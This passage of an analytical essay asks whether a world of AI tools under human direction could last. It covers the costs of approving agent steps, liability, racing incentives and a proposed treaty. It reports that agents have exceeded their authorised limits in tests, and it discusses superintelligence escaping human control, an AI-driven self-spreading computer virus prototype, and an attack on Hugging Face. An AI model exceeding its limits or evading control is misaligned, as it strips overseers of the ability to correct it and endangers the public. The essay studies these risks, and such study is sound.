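A tool-AI world could last for decades only if people kept directing their AI even when letting it act alone would be quicker or cheaper. Writers on AI have argued since 2012 about whether people would do this. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly favours those who expected agents to spread, though it doesn't show that governments are unable to stop that spread.

### The Google Maps proposal

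The argument began in 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in which Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He complained, among other things, that the institute planned for AI agents and neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool.

Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore it. Karnofsky thought that any planning program first works out which action would score highest. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to a person. If programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can write a program that describes the action instead of taking it. He thought this should be the "default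 picture" of how AGI would work, because nearly all existing software could already run that way.

Some people told him that a tool would still have to act to gather data. He replied that it could explain what data it needed, and that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once these had proved harmless. Others expected programmers to build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He said the right response then would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. So the original case for tool AI already included the possible need for enforcement.

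Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) grants that tools might be the right approach but denies that they are simple. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason is a tree of billions of possible moves. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm that the protein would fold as promised. AlphaFold could now help predict the folding, but people would still need a trial to confirm the cure. Developers could train the tool to give only plans that people understand, but then its explanations might be selected for their effect on the reader. Drexler's rule for scoring advice, described earlier, is an attempt to solve this problem.

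Yudkowsky also disputed that software usually asks for permission before acting. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input. Programmers leave people out whenever consulting them takes more time and effort than their advice is worth. This was his most useful point, because it suggests which approvals will disappear as AI improves.

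Karnofsky later took the risks of AI much more seriously, as he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had once guessed that AI experts had good reasons not to worry, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons.

### Why Gwern expected agents to win

The best-known case against tool AI is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern claims that agents will be worth more than tools because they don't have to wait for people, and more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from.

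The claim about waiting follows from the bottleneck formula. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. A rival program without a supervisor doesn't have this limit. As the AI improves, the supervisor causes a larger share of the delay and catches fewer mistakes.

Chess went through this whole process. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

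Gwern adds that customers want results rather than advice, just as people who ask for directions really want to be at their destination. He accepts that regulation or fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says that "the pressure will always be there".

His claim about learning concerns the choices a system makes while it computes or trains. It can focus on the important parts of a question, spend longer on hard ones, pick the most informative examples to study, or decide which experiment to run next. Suppose a biologist wants to know at which of 1,000 temperatures an enzyme stops working. She needs nearly 1,000 tests to be sure of the answer if she has to choose them all in advance, but only 10 if she can use each result to halve the remaining range.

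Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. In those cases it can just answer the question, as a tool would. The proof compares only performance, but a buyer would also care about what the agent might do when it shouldn't act.

The claim about learning is probably true, but it is less of a problem for a tool-AI world than it seems. A program that halves a range of temperatures makes choices, and nobody would call it dangerous. Most language models, including those that only answer questions, already choose which parts of a text to focus on, and they acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text that somebody else had collected. Aguirre's test concerns complex action in the real world, so it would not apply to these internal choices. The difficulty arises when a system would learn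 most by searching the internet, buying a chemical or running a program on somebody else's computer. Such a system will be hard to confine without making it worse.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another pressure to turn tools into agents. Suppose an airline asks a tool for the best plan to rebook 300 stranded passengers using the airline's available resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which can work faster than any staff member. The best plan may therefore be to connect it to the booking system and let it do the job. The tool could recommend this without having any desires of its own, because it may be good advice.

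### Do customers need a general agent?

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* gives the most developed reply to this kind of argument, although he was not answering Gwern in particular. He argues that customers pay for services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability an AI could have. A company can sell bounded services and develop new ones when customers want them. Some services may act on their own. A driverless car takes its passengers to their destination, as Gwern says they want, without being able to do anything else. A general agent would need all the same abilities, so Drexler sees little benefit in combining them.

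This argument is convincing for driving and chip design, where people can specify the job in advance. It is less convincing for a personal assistant, whose work depends on what arrives in the inbox each day. Someone would have to divide that work into services, and using a general agent avoids that step.

Drexler also distinguishes participation, guidance and monitoring. A person who participates does part of the work, so everything may have to wait for them. A person who guides sets the objectives and assesses the results, and one who monitors watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Guidance and monitoring need not delay the work. Drexler makes this point about basic AI research and warns that applications raise other problems, but the distinction is useful for both. Monitoring, however, works only if somebody can stop the harm in time or undo it, which is possible for a deleted file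 that has a backup but not for an email that has been sent.

Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expects people to build AGI unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many want to, and he expects good AI services to make it easier. If he is right, a tool-AI world would have to forbid general agents, though it would lose little by doing so.

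### What approval costs

People would have to give up some speed to stay in charge, and how much depends on how many steps they approve. Suppose an AI does a task in 500 steps of one second each. Left alone, it finishes in 8 minutes and 20 seconds. If a person spends a minute approving each step, the task takes almost eight and a half hours, or 61 times as long. If only 5% of the steps need approval, the person makes 25 decisions and the task takes about 33 minutes, or four times as long.

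In general, if a share *f* of the steps needs approval, the task takes

1 + *f* × (approval time / step time)

times as long as it would without a supervisor. The table gives the result for a one-minute approval.

| Length of each step | Approve every step | Approve 5% | Approve 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 61 times as long | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 minute | 2 times | 1.05 times | 1.01 times |
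| 1 hour | 1.02 times | Almost no change | Almost no change |

Oversight therefore adds relatively little delay where the work is slow. In the antibiotic search, each round of experiments might take a week, so the chemists could spend a morning deciding whether to start the next one and hardly delay the drug. The same goes for construction, farming and clinical trials. Waiting for approval slows the work far more in programming, trading and office work, where the AI's steps take seconds. These are also the easiest places to deploy an agent.

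The supervisor's time costs money too. A supervisor who approved all 500 steps would spend more than eight hours doing so, and might as well have done the job. One who approved 25 steps could supervise about 19 such tasks in an eight-hour day. A company that could choose its own level of oversight would probably have supervisors approve only a small share of the steps, perhaps smaller than the public would want.

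How well this works then depends on which steps the supervisor checks. If one step in 500 is harmful and the supervisor checks a random 5%, the harmful step has a 95% chance of getting through. A rule that stops the AI before it spends money, contacts a stranger or changes its own permissions would work much better, because many of the worst mistakes are of a few recognisable kinds. It would still miss harm from a series of steps that each look innocent. The one-minute figure also assumes that the supervisor is awake and paying attention. An agent that needs approval at midnight may have to wait until morning, and such delays will tempt its owner to turn approvals off.

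### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky's prediction looked rather good when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, because ChatGPT was far more general than earlier software and only answered questions. But developers soon gave such models tools and let them act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. It also argues that training AIs to be more effective makes them behave more like agents, whether or not anybody wants that.

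Ordinary people have adopted agents quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers. Dots can act without waiting for a request, browsing the web, sending email and buying things through the accounts the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's rival agent in a month and a half. The number of accounts doesn't measure how much people let their agents do, but these agents are not the bounded services that Drexler described.

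The agents have also become much more capable. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, METR estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

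Equal multiples on this scale don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This finding makes the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, which began above 30 minutes.

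A more serious objection is that agents perform better on tidy tests than in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

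Human judgement is still worth paying for where nobody can check the answer automatically, such as when choosing a line of research. Chess players lost their role because machines became better than them at almost every part of the game. Machines have not reached that point in most professions, and until they do, employers have their own reasons to keep people involved.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary commercial work. It tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. About 13 months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

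A client can save money with an agent that fails more than half the time by trying it first and hiring a person if it fails. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, and running the agent and checking its work costs $50. With a success rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first raises the average cost to $635. At 41.3%, it lowers the cost to about $402. Trying the agent first saves money once it succeeds more than about 8% of the time, so a client might ignore agents for years and then switch within a few months. The client would check the finished work without approving any of the steps.

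None of these measures directly compares an agent with an equally capable tool used by a skilled person. The GitHub study described earlier comes closest, since adding agents to autocomplete tripled the gain in software releases. Gwern's prediction that people would prefer agents has held up well so far. A company that stops requiring approvals saves time but takes a risk, because agents have exceeded their authorised limits in tests.

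### Would liability hold companies back?

Aguirre wants to make companies pay for that risk. Under the usual American rule, someone suing over an accident must show that the company was at fault. Aguirre thinks this would be very hard with AI, because nobody fully understands how the systems work and several companies may have helped build one. He would therefore impose strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, making the developer responsible for harm without proof of fault. The law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. He would also make liability joint and several, so that everyone responsible for the system would be liable and they would have to divide the bill among themselves.

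Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre proposes this because lawsuits take years and often end in fines too small to matter to a huge company. Judges could also order a company to stop dangerous work. The ordinary fault-based rule would apply if a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or used little computing power. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could make it safe.

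Whether AI tools would remain tools depends on how the profit from removing human control compares with the liability for the resulting damage. Suppose an AI company could earn an extra $300 million a year by letting its agent work without human approval, and the resulting accidents would do $500 million of damage in an average year. If victims can prove fault in only a fifth of cases, the company expects to pay $100 million, so it drops the approvals. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault, so the company expects to pay the full $500 million and keeps the approvals, as Aguirre intends.

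If working without approvals were worth $2 billion a year, the company would drop them under either rule and pay for the accidents. That might even be the right decision, as long as the victims were compensated. Companies still transport petrol and explosives under strict liability, but more carefully than they would without it. So liability would probably discourage autonomy where it saves only a little time, but not where it is very profitable.

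Liability works worst for the disasters that most worry Aguirre. Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion a year. But a company worth $1 trillion can pay at most $1 trillion, so its expected bill is at most $1 billion a year, a twentieth of the harm. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Personal liability helps a little, since an executive who doesn't care about a fine may still fear prison, but only if prosecutors can prove gross negligence or worse.

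The exemption for passive systems would also probably not cover agents under the cheapest form of oversight, in which a person approves only some of the steps. An agent that stopped for approval at 25 of its 500 steps would still do the other 475 by itself. Its developer would have to argue instead that the approvals made the whole system safe and controllable. If regulators accepted such arguments, companies would have a good reason to design better approvals. If they didn't, a company that had already decided to sell an agent would save money on liability by adding approvals only if they prevented accidents.

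Liability does have the advantage of speed, because legislators could clarify it without first writing detailed technical standards. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force. But Aguirre himself says that liability is "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks to the public, and he wants licences and limits on computing power as well. Unlike most lawsuits, a licensing requirement can take effect before anybody is hurt, by stopping a company from training a dangerous system.

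## Could the arrangement survive rivalry and misuse?

Licensing rules can stop a company only in a country whose government wants to enforce them. A tool-AI world also needs rival governments to refrain from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and it needs ways to deal with people who use the permitted tools to attack others.

### When would it pay to break away?

Suppose a government is thinking of building superintelligence in secret. It scores the outcome at 10 if it controls the result, −20 if it loses control, and 6 if everyone goes on holding back. If *p* is its own estimate of the chance that it would keep control, breaking away pays when

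10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 6

so *p* has to be more than 26/30, or about 87%. A government that was 80% confident would do better to hold back. The same sum applies to a company that could escape its government's attention.

The scores are invented, and changing them changes the threshold. A government losing a war might score continued restraint at −5, and would then break away at 50%. A leader who valued controlling superintelligence at 40 would break away at 43%. If tool AI made the world richer and restraint were worth 8, the threshold would be 93%, so greater prosperity would also help the arrangement last.

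Fear of a rival can matter more than any of this. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the rival will break away if the government doesn't, and that living under the rival's superintelligence would be worth −5. Suppose too that the rival would be just as likely to keep control, and that a government that moves now will get there first. Breaking away then pays when

*p* > 26(1 − *q*) / (30 − 15*q*)

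| Chance that the rival breaks away | Confidence needed, if the rival is equally likely to keep control | Confidence needed, if the rival is sure to lose control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% |
| 10% | 82% | 78% |
| 25% | 74% | 65% |
| 50% | 58% | 43% |
| 75% | 35% | 22% |
| 90% | 16% | 9% |

The last column is for a government that trusts its own engineers but thinks its rival's are reckless, which is probably a common opinion. Such a government has even more reason to act before its rival does.

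Two governments can therefore both prefer restraint and still race. If both put the chance of keeping control at 80%, neither would break away from a rival it trusted, but either would race if it saw a 14% chance that the other was about to leave. If both put it at 20%, the arrangement survives until one of them is 87% sure that the other is about to leave.

Enforcement can make up for some overconfidence. If getting caught has a payoff of 0, a 40% chance of being caught in time deters even a government that is certain it would keep control, as long as it trusts its rival. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival will break away regardless, the chance of being caught in time must rise to 76%. Deterrence therefore depends as much on what the two sides believe about control and about each other as on inspections.

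The model leaves out any harm from hurrying, but a race could lower the chance of control. Suppose the rival is certain to go ahead, and joining would give each side an even chance of finishing first. Joining is then the better choice only if the chance of control stays above two-thirds of what it would be with the rival working alone. If a race would cut that chance from 60% to 30%, a government should stay out, even though the rival would then finish first.

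Governments might also enforce restraint by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes. Zvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a country facing such a bid knows it may soon be too late to act, so it might consider anything up to outright war. The threat of sabotage could deter a bid that everyone can see coming, but it is more dangerous when spies only suspect one, because a mistaken attack could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

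### Would superintelligence obey whoever built it?

Aguirre would put *p* close to zero. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that owners gain power from AI while it is a tool, but lose power to it as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. Winning a race to superintelligence would only decide "who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world".

He expands his earlier definition of meaningful human control to require that people can change a system's goals, limit its behaviour and shut it down in an emergency. If a superintelligence had its own goals, people would have to do this against an opponent that was faster and better at strategy. He also expects companies in a race to skimp on controls and hand over decisions to AI, which makes failure more likely even if control is possible in principle.

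Aguirre thinks people would lose control even of a superintelligence that wanted to help them. He imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. For the company, an hour's meeting lasts two days and a night's sleep more than two weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, explains that well-meaning staff find ways round the boss because otherwise nothing would get done.

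Jack Clark finds this "quite persuasive", which is notable because he works at Anthropic. He thinks such arguments are getting harder to rebut because problems that Aguirre and others predicted now appear in ordinary AI systems. These problems are good evidence that training can go wrong in the predicted ways, though people can still switch those systems off.

If Aguirre is right, the usual argument for racing China makes little sense. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

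One objection is that people won't have to control superintelligence unaided. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes an argument that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, indefinitely. This is a serious possibility, but the risk of losing control accumulates with each generation. If each step has a 95% chance of working, people have a 60% chance of still being in control after ten generations. Raising that to 87% would require each step to work 98.6% of the time. Scher and colleagues add that the first AIs able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build.

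Another objection is that losing control might not be so bad. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that an AGI with the wrong goals would probably cooperate with people or avoid them rather than conquer them. Powerful groups often leave each other alone, but usually because fighting would hurt both sides, and people might have little to threaten a superintelligence with. If the objection is right and losing control is worth 0 instead of −20, the threshold for breaking away falls from 87% to 60%.

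Aguirre's standard of control may also be too strict. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a school teacher can be in control of a class without dictating what every child does. Shareholders also control companies they hardly think about. But they can rely on courts and police to enforce their control, and the owners of a superintelligence would have nobody to enforce theirs. The paper also says people can lose some control to AI far less capable than superintelligence, so a tool-AI world would face that risk too.

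Aguirre concedes that people might control a superintelligence if they built it from formally verified systems and expanded its abilities slowly. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how companies work now.

Aguirre concludes that control is impossible, but the arrangement requires only a weaker claim. A government that trusts its rivals should hold back if it sees even a 20% chance of losing control. Persuading both Washington and Beijing that the risk is that high is much easier than proving that control is impossible.

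### MIRI's proposed agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written the most detailed plan for holding rivals to such an arrangement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI by present methods. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent this and would be the first members of its governing council. Abecassis, who co-wrote the plan, compares the coalition to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

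The agreement limits how many calculations a developer may use to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, required. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement explicitly exempts safe, specialised systems such as driverless cars.

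To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to check whether people were running old models or training new ones. The coalition would impose sanctions on a country that broke the rules and, if these failed, could take stronger measures to disrupt its work.

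The agreement also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it is necessary. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold a year, so the limits would soon stop working without the ban. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to keep track of.

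Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. They consider such abuse a smaller danger than letting perhaps one to ten people control a superintelligence. The comparison is fair if somebody would otherwise build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, though they think this is unlikely.

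An episode of Clearer Thinking with Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, considers the precedents of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the genetic engineering of embryos. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also draws on the 1991 START treaty, which took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the computing needed for a dangerous AI fell threefold each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but none has used them in war since 1945. Nuclear treaties have therefore survived failures, whereas an agreement on superintelligence might not survive a single one.

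### Tools that make the forbidden step easier

People in a tool-AI world would keep improving programming assistants and mathematical provers, which researchers could use to find better ways of training AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

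Suppose it takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations today to train a dangerous model. The table shows how soon somebody could train one within MIRI's limits, depending on how fast training methods improve.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Years until it fits under the prohibition | Years until it needs no approval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times (AI tools double the pace of research) | 2 | 4 |
| 3 times (the historical rate) | 4 | 8 |
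| 1.5 times | 11 | 23 |
| 1.1 times | 48 | 97 |

To last for decades, the arrangement would have to stop nearly all progress in training methods. Even one discovery could seriously weaken the arrangement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed for training about sevenfold. Governments could respond by lowering the limits on computing, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it wrong.

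Keeping track of researchers also works less well if AI can do the research. A small group with a good model might not need any of the experts the inspectors are watching. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new models, which would mean more intrusive inspections. They wanted to stop before that point. Judging by Amodei's account, it is already too late for that, so an agreement signed now would need rules on what people may ask existing models to do.

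### Attackers with good tools

Limits on superintelligence do little to stop people from misusing weaker systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning of attacks with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". A system that designs vaccines has to be able to identify what makes viruses dangerous, and one that finds flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner.

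Cyberattacks are the more immediate problem. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus built by researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. The virus uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' chips to work out how to infect more. Anyone can download these models, so no company can cut off the virus's access by closing an account.

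Defenders have some advantages. A company can run a flaw-finding tool on its software before release, when attackers haven't seen it, and every flaw it repairs is gone for good. Claude's attack on HAWK helped HAWK's designers for this reason. The danger is greatest in the first few years, when attackers have the tools but hospitals and power stations still run old software. Aguirre's proposed tools for rewriting such software securely would shorten that period if governments paid for the work.

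People can't repair the human body in the same way. Amodei thinks two months could have been enough to approve the COVID-19 vaccines. If the number of people infected doubles every week, it grows about 500-fold in nine weeks, so even a vaccine approved that quickly would come too late for many people. The better defences come earlier, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, or work against any germ, such as masks and filtered air. The d/acc movement favours this sort of technology, most of which needs no AI.

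Scher and colleagues don't think defence is enough. They expect that some new technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will always favour the attacker, and that others will do so until defenders catch up. They also fear new inventions from superintelligence, such as advanced nanotechnology. But a world without superintelligence would be less likely to face those inventions, so defence has a better chance there.

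In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the opposite argument, that AI systems are likely to be among our best tools for defending against AI that others misuse or build carelessly. This is a good reason to give defenders the best permitted tools before anyone else, but a weaker reason to build a superintelligent defender, because people would have to control the defender too.

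Bostrom points out that other risks accumulate during a delay. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 20 years and 39% over a century. A terrible attack could also end the arrangement without killing everyone. Frightened people might decide that life without superintelligence was worth much less than 6, and governments would then take bigger risks to get a stronger defender.

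### What rivals accepted in 2026

The events of late 2026 give some idea of what companies and governments will agree to. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies and, as far as possible, an understanding with authoritarian governments. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

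Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had already dissented. Governments were less keen. Parekh writes that "Washington and Beijing pass", and White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers elsewhere divided. Leavy (2026) makes the usual objection in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

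On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an agreement at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each side might use a hotline to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack, though this is far from an agreement to hold back.

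In November, Amodei proposed a legal limit on how quickly companies could use new AI models to improve AI. Parekh reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model this way, and that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days and delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have objected.

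The companies have kept these delays short enough that they would not lose their lead if China did not join them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A 90-day wait is shorter than that, but two in a row would use up the lead, and a 20-year wait would outlast any lead.

Amodei also rejects a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. In the model's terms, he thinks the rival will probably go ahead, restraint is worth less than success, and the chance of keeping control is high. Anyone who believes all this should not hold back for long. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, so evidence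 about control could still change what the companies accept.

Governments can also act quickly. The American order to Anthropic kept the company's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026. But governments so far lack a reason to join a rival in holding AI back for years.

### Years, decades or for good?

If the arrangement has the same chance of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting is easy to calculate.

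| Chance of collapse each year | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | Almost no chance |

A tool-AI world could probably last for several years if the United States and China both wanted it. Training the most powerful models still takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, and neither government would have much time to fall behind. Without China, the United States could hold back for months at most before it lost its lead. The two governments have not yet agreed to such an arrangement, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist.

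The arrangement could last for decades, but it probably would not. Governments would have to hold down progress in training methods throughout, despite many elections and changes of leader. Success in safety research would make the arrangement harder to sustain, because as scientists learned to control more powerful AI, each government's estimate of *p* would rise towards the point where breaking away would be in its interest. The more optimistic government would reach that point first. The arrangement would be weakest shortly before it was due to end, unless the two sides had agreed beforehand on who would judge the evidence and how they would proceed together.

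A permanent tool-AI world is very unlikely. To have a 90% chance of lasting even a century, it would have to keep its yearly risk of collapse to about 0.1%, even as the computing needed for superintelligence fell and more countries and companies became able to build it. The best hope for permanence is that Aguirre is right about control and everyone capable of building superintelligence comes to agree with him.

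## What do stories about banned thinking machines imagine?

Novelists have imagined bans that last much longer. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a ban on advanced machinery has held for about 500 years, and in Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a ban on thinking machines has held for about 10,000. Both writers worked out how such a ban might begin, what people would use instead and who would benefit.

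### The watch in the museum

The narrator of *Erewhon* crosses a mountain range and finds people living roughly as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. Officials search him and are appalled to find a watch. They take him to a museum full of broken steam engines and clocks, where he lets them add the watch to the collection. His language teacher says that having a watch is almost as bad as having typhus, which is a serious charge because Erewhonians go to prison for being ill.

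In Butler's *Erewhon*, the narrator later learns that a single book led to the destruction of the machines. Butler spends three chapters on this book. Its fictional writer fears how fast machines are changing rather than any existing machine, since they have advanced far more in a few centuries than animals have. To the objection that machines can't reproduce without people, he replies that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. When others say machines will always be servants, he answers that people would die out in six weeks if they lost every machine and the knowledge of how to make more, and that anyone who neglects the best machines loses to competitors who don't.

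He expects people to give way gradually and contentedly, because most will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument about AI about 150 years later.

The author wants to destroy all the improvements of the previous 300 years, and would have preferred 500. The Erewhonians settle on 271 years after a long dispute over whether to save the mangle, a machine for pressing laundry. That limit is just long enough to include the mangle in the ban. MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would presumably cause similar disputes over AI systems close to it.

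The ban leads to civil wars that reportedly kill half the population. The opponents of machinery fight with every known improvement in weapons and invent several more. After winning, they wreck the complicated machines and burn the engineers' workshops and books. Three centuries later, scholars begin to collect the fragments, but by then nobody wants to use them.

Butler doesn't describe anyone smuggling machines, but the Erewhonians had been very good at evading an earlier ban on meat. That law let people eat animals that had died naturally or killed themselves, so people soon claimed that sheep were running onto butchers' knives. When a judge allowed people to kill animals in self-defence, shops sold lamb with an inspector's certificate that the animal had attacked somebody. The ban on machines probably lasted better because its supporters had destroyed both the machines and the instructions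 for making them, whereas sheep were still plentiful. A ban on AI would now be more like the ban on meat, because people all over the world already have copies of powerful models.

### How far was Butler joking?

Butler first tried the idea in 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he predicted that machines would one day keep humans the way humans keep horses and dogs. He called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. He then offered the subject free of charge to the members of the Philosophical Society, which suggests he was not entirely serious.

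In a letter to Charles Darwin in May 1872, Butler called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun". His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by the theologian Joseph Butler, and he wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense sound reasonable.

This is good evidence that he was joking, but he also had a reason to play the theory down, because some critics thought he was laughing at Darwin, whom he admired. He also kept returning to the joke for nine years, rewriting it for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel.

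Butler seems to have been more serious about the reply. In the novel, a second author argues that machines are only extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a giant foot that 500 people can share. This passage apparently came from another of Butler's early articles. In a 1901 preface, he explained that the article had led him to a theory of living things that he still considered sound.

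The second author thinks of machines much as supporters of tool AI do, but he fears that people's bodies will waste away as machines do more for them. Counting machines as limbs, he also notes that only millionaires have the full set, since a poor man can't hire a special train. Aguirre's loyal assistants are partly an answer to this problem.

### People in place of computers

The ban in *Dune* dates from a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad. *On the Origins of Dune's Butlerian Jihad* traces the idea to Samuel Butler, and the name suggests him. The revolt led to a religious commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

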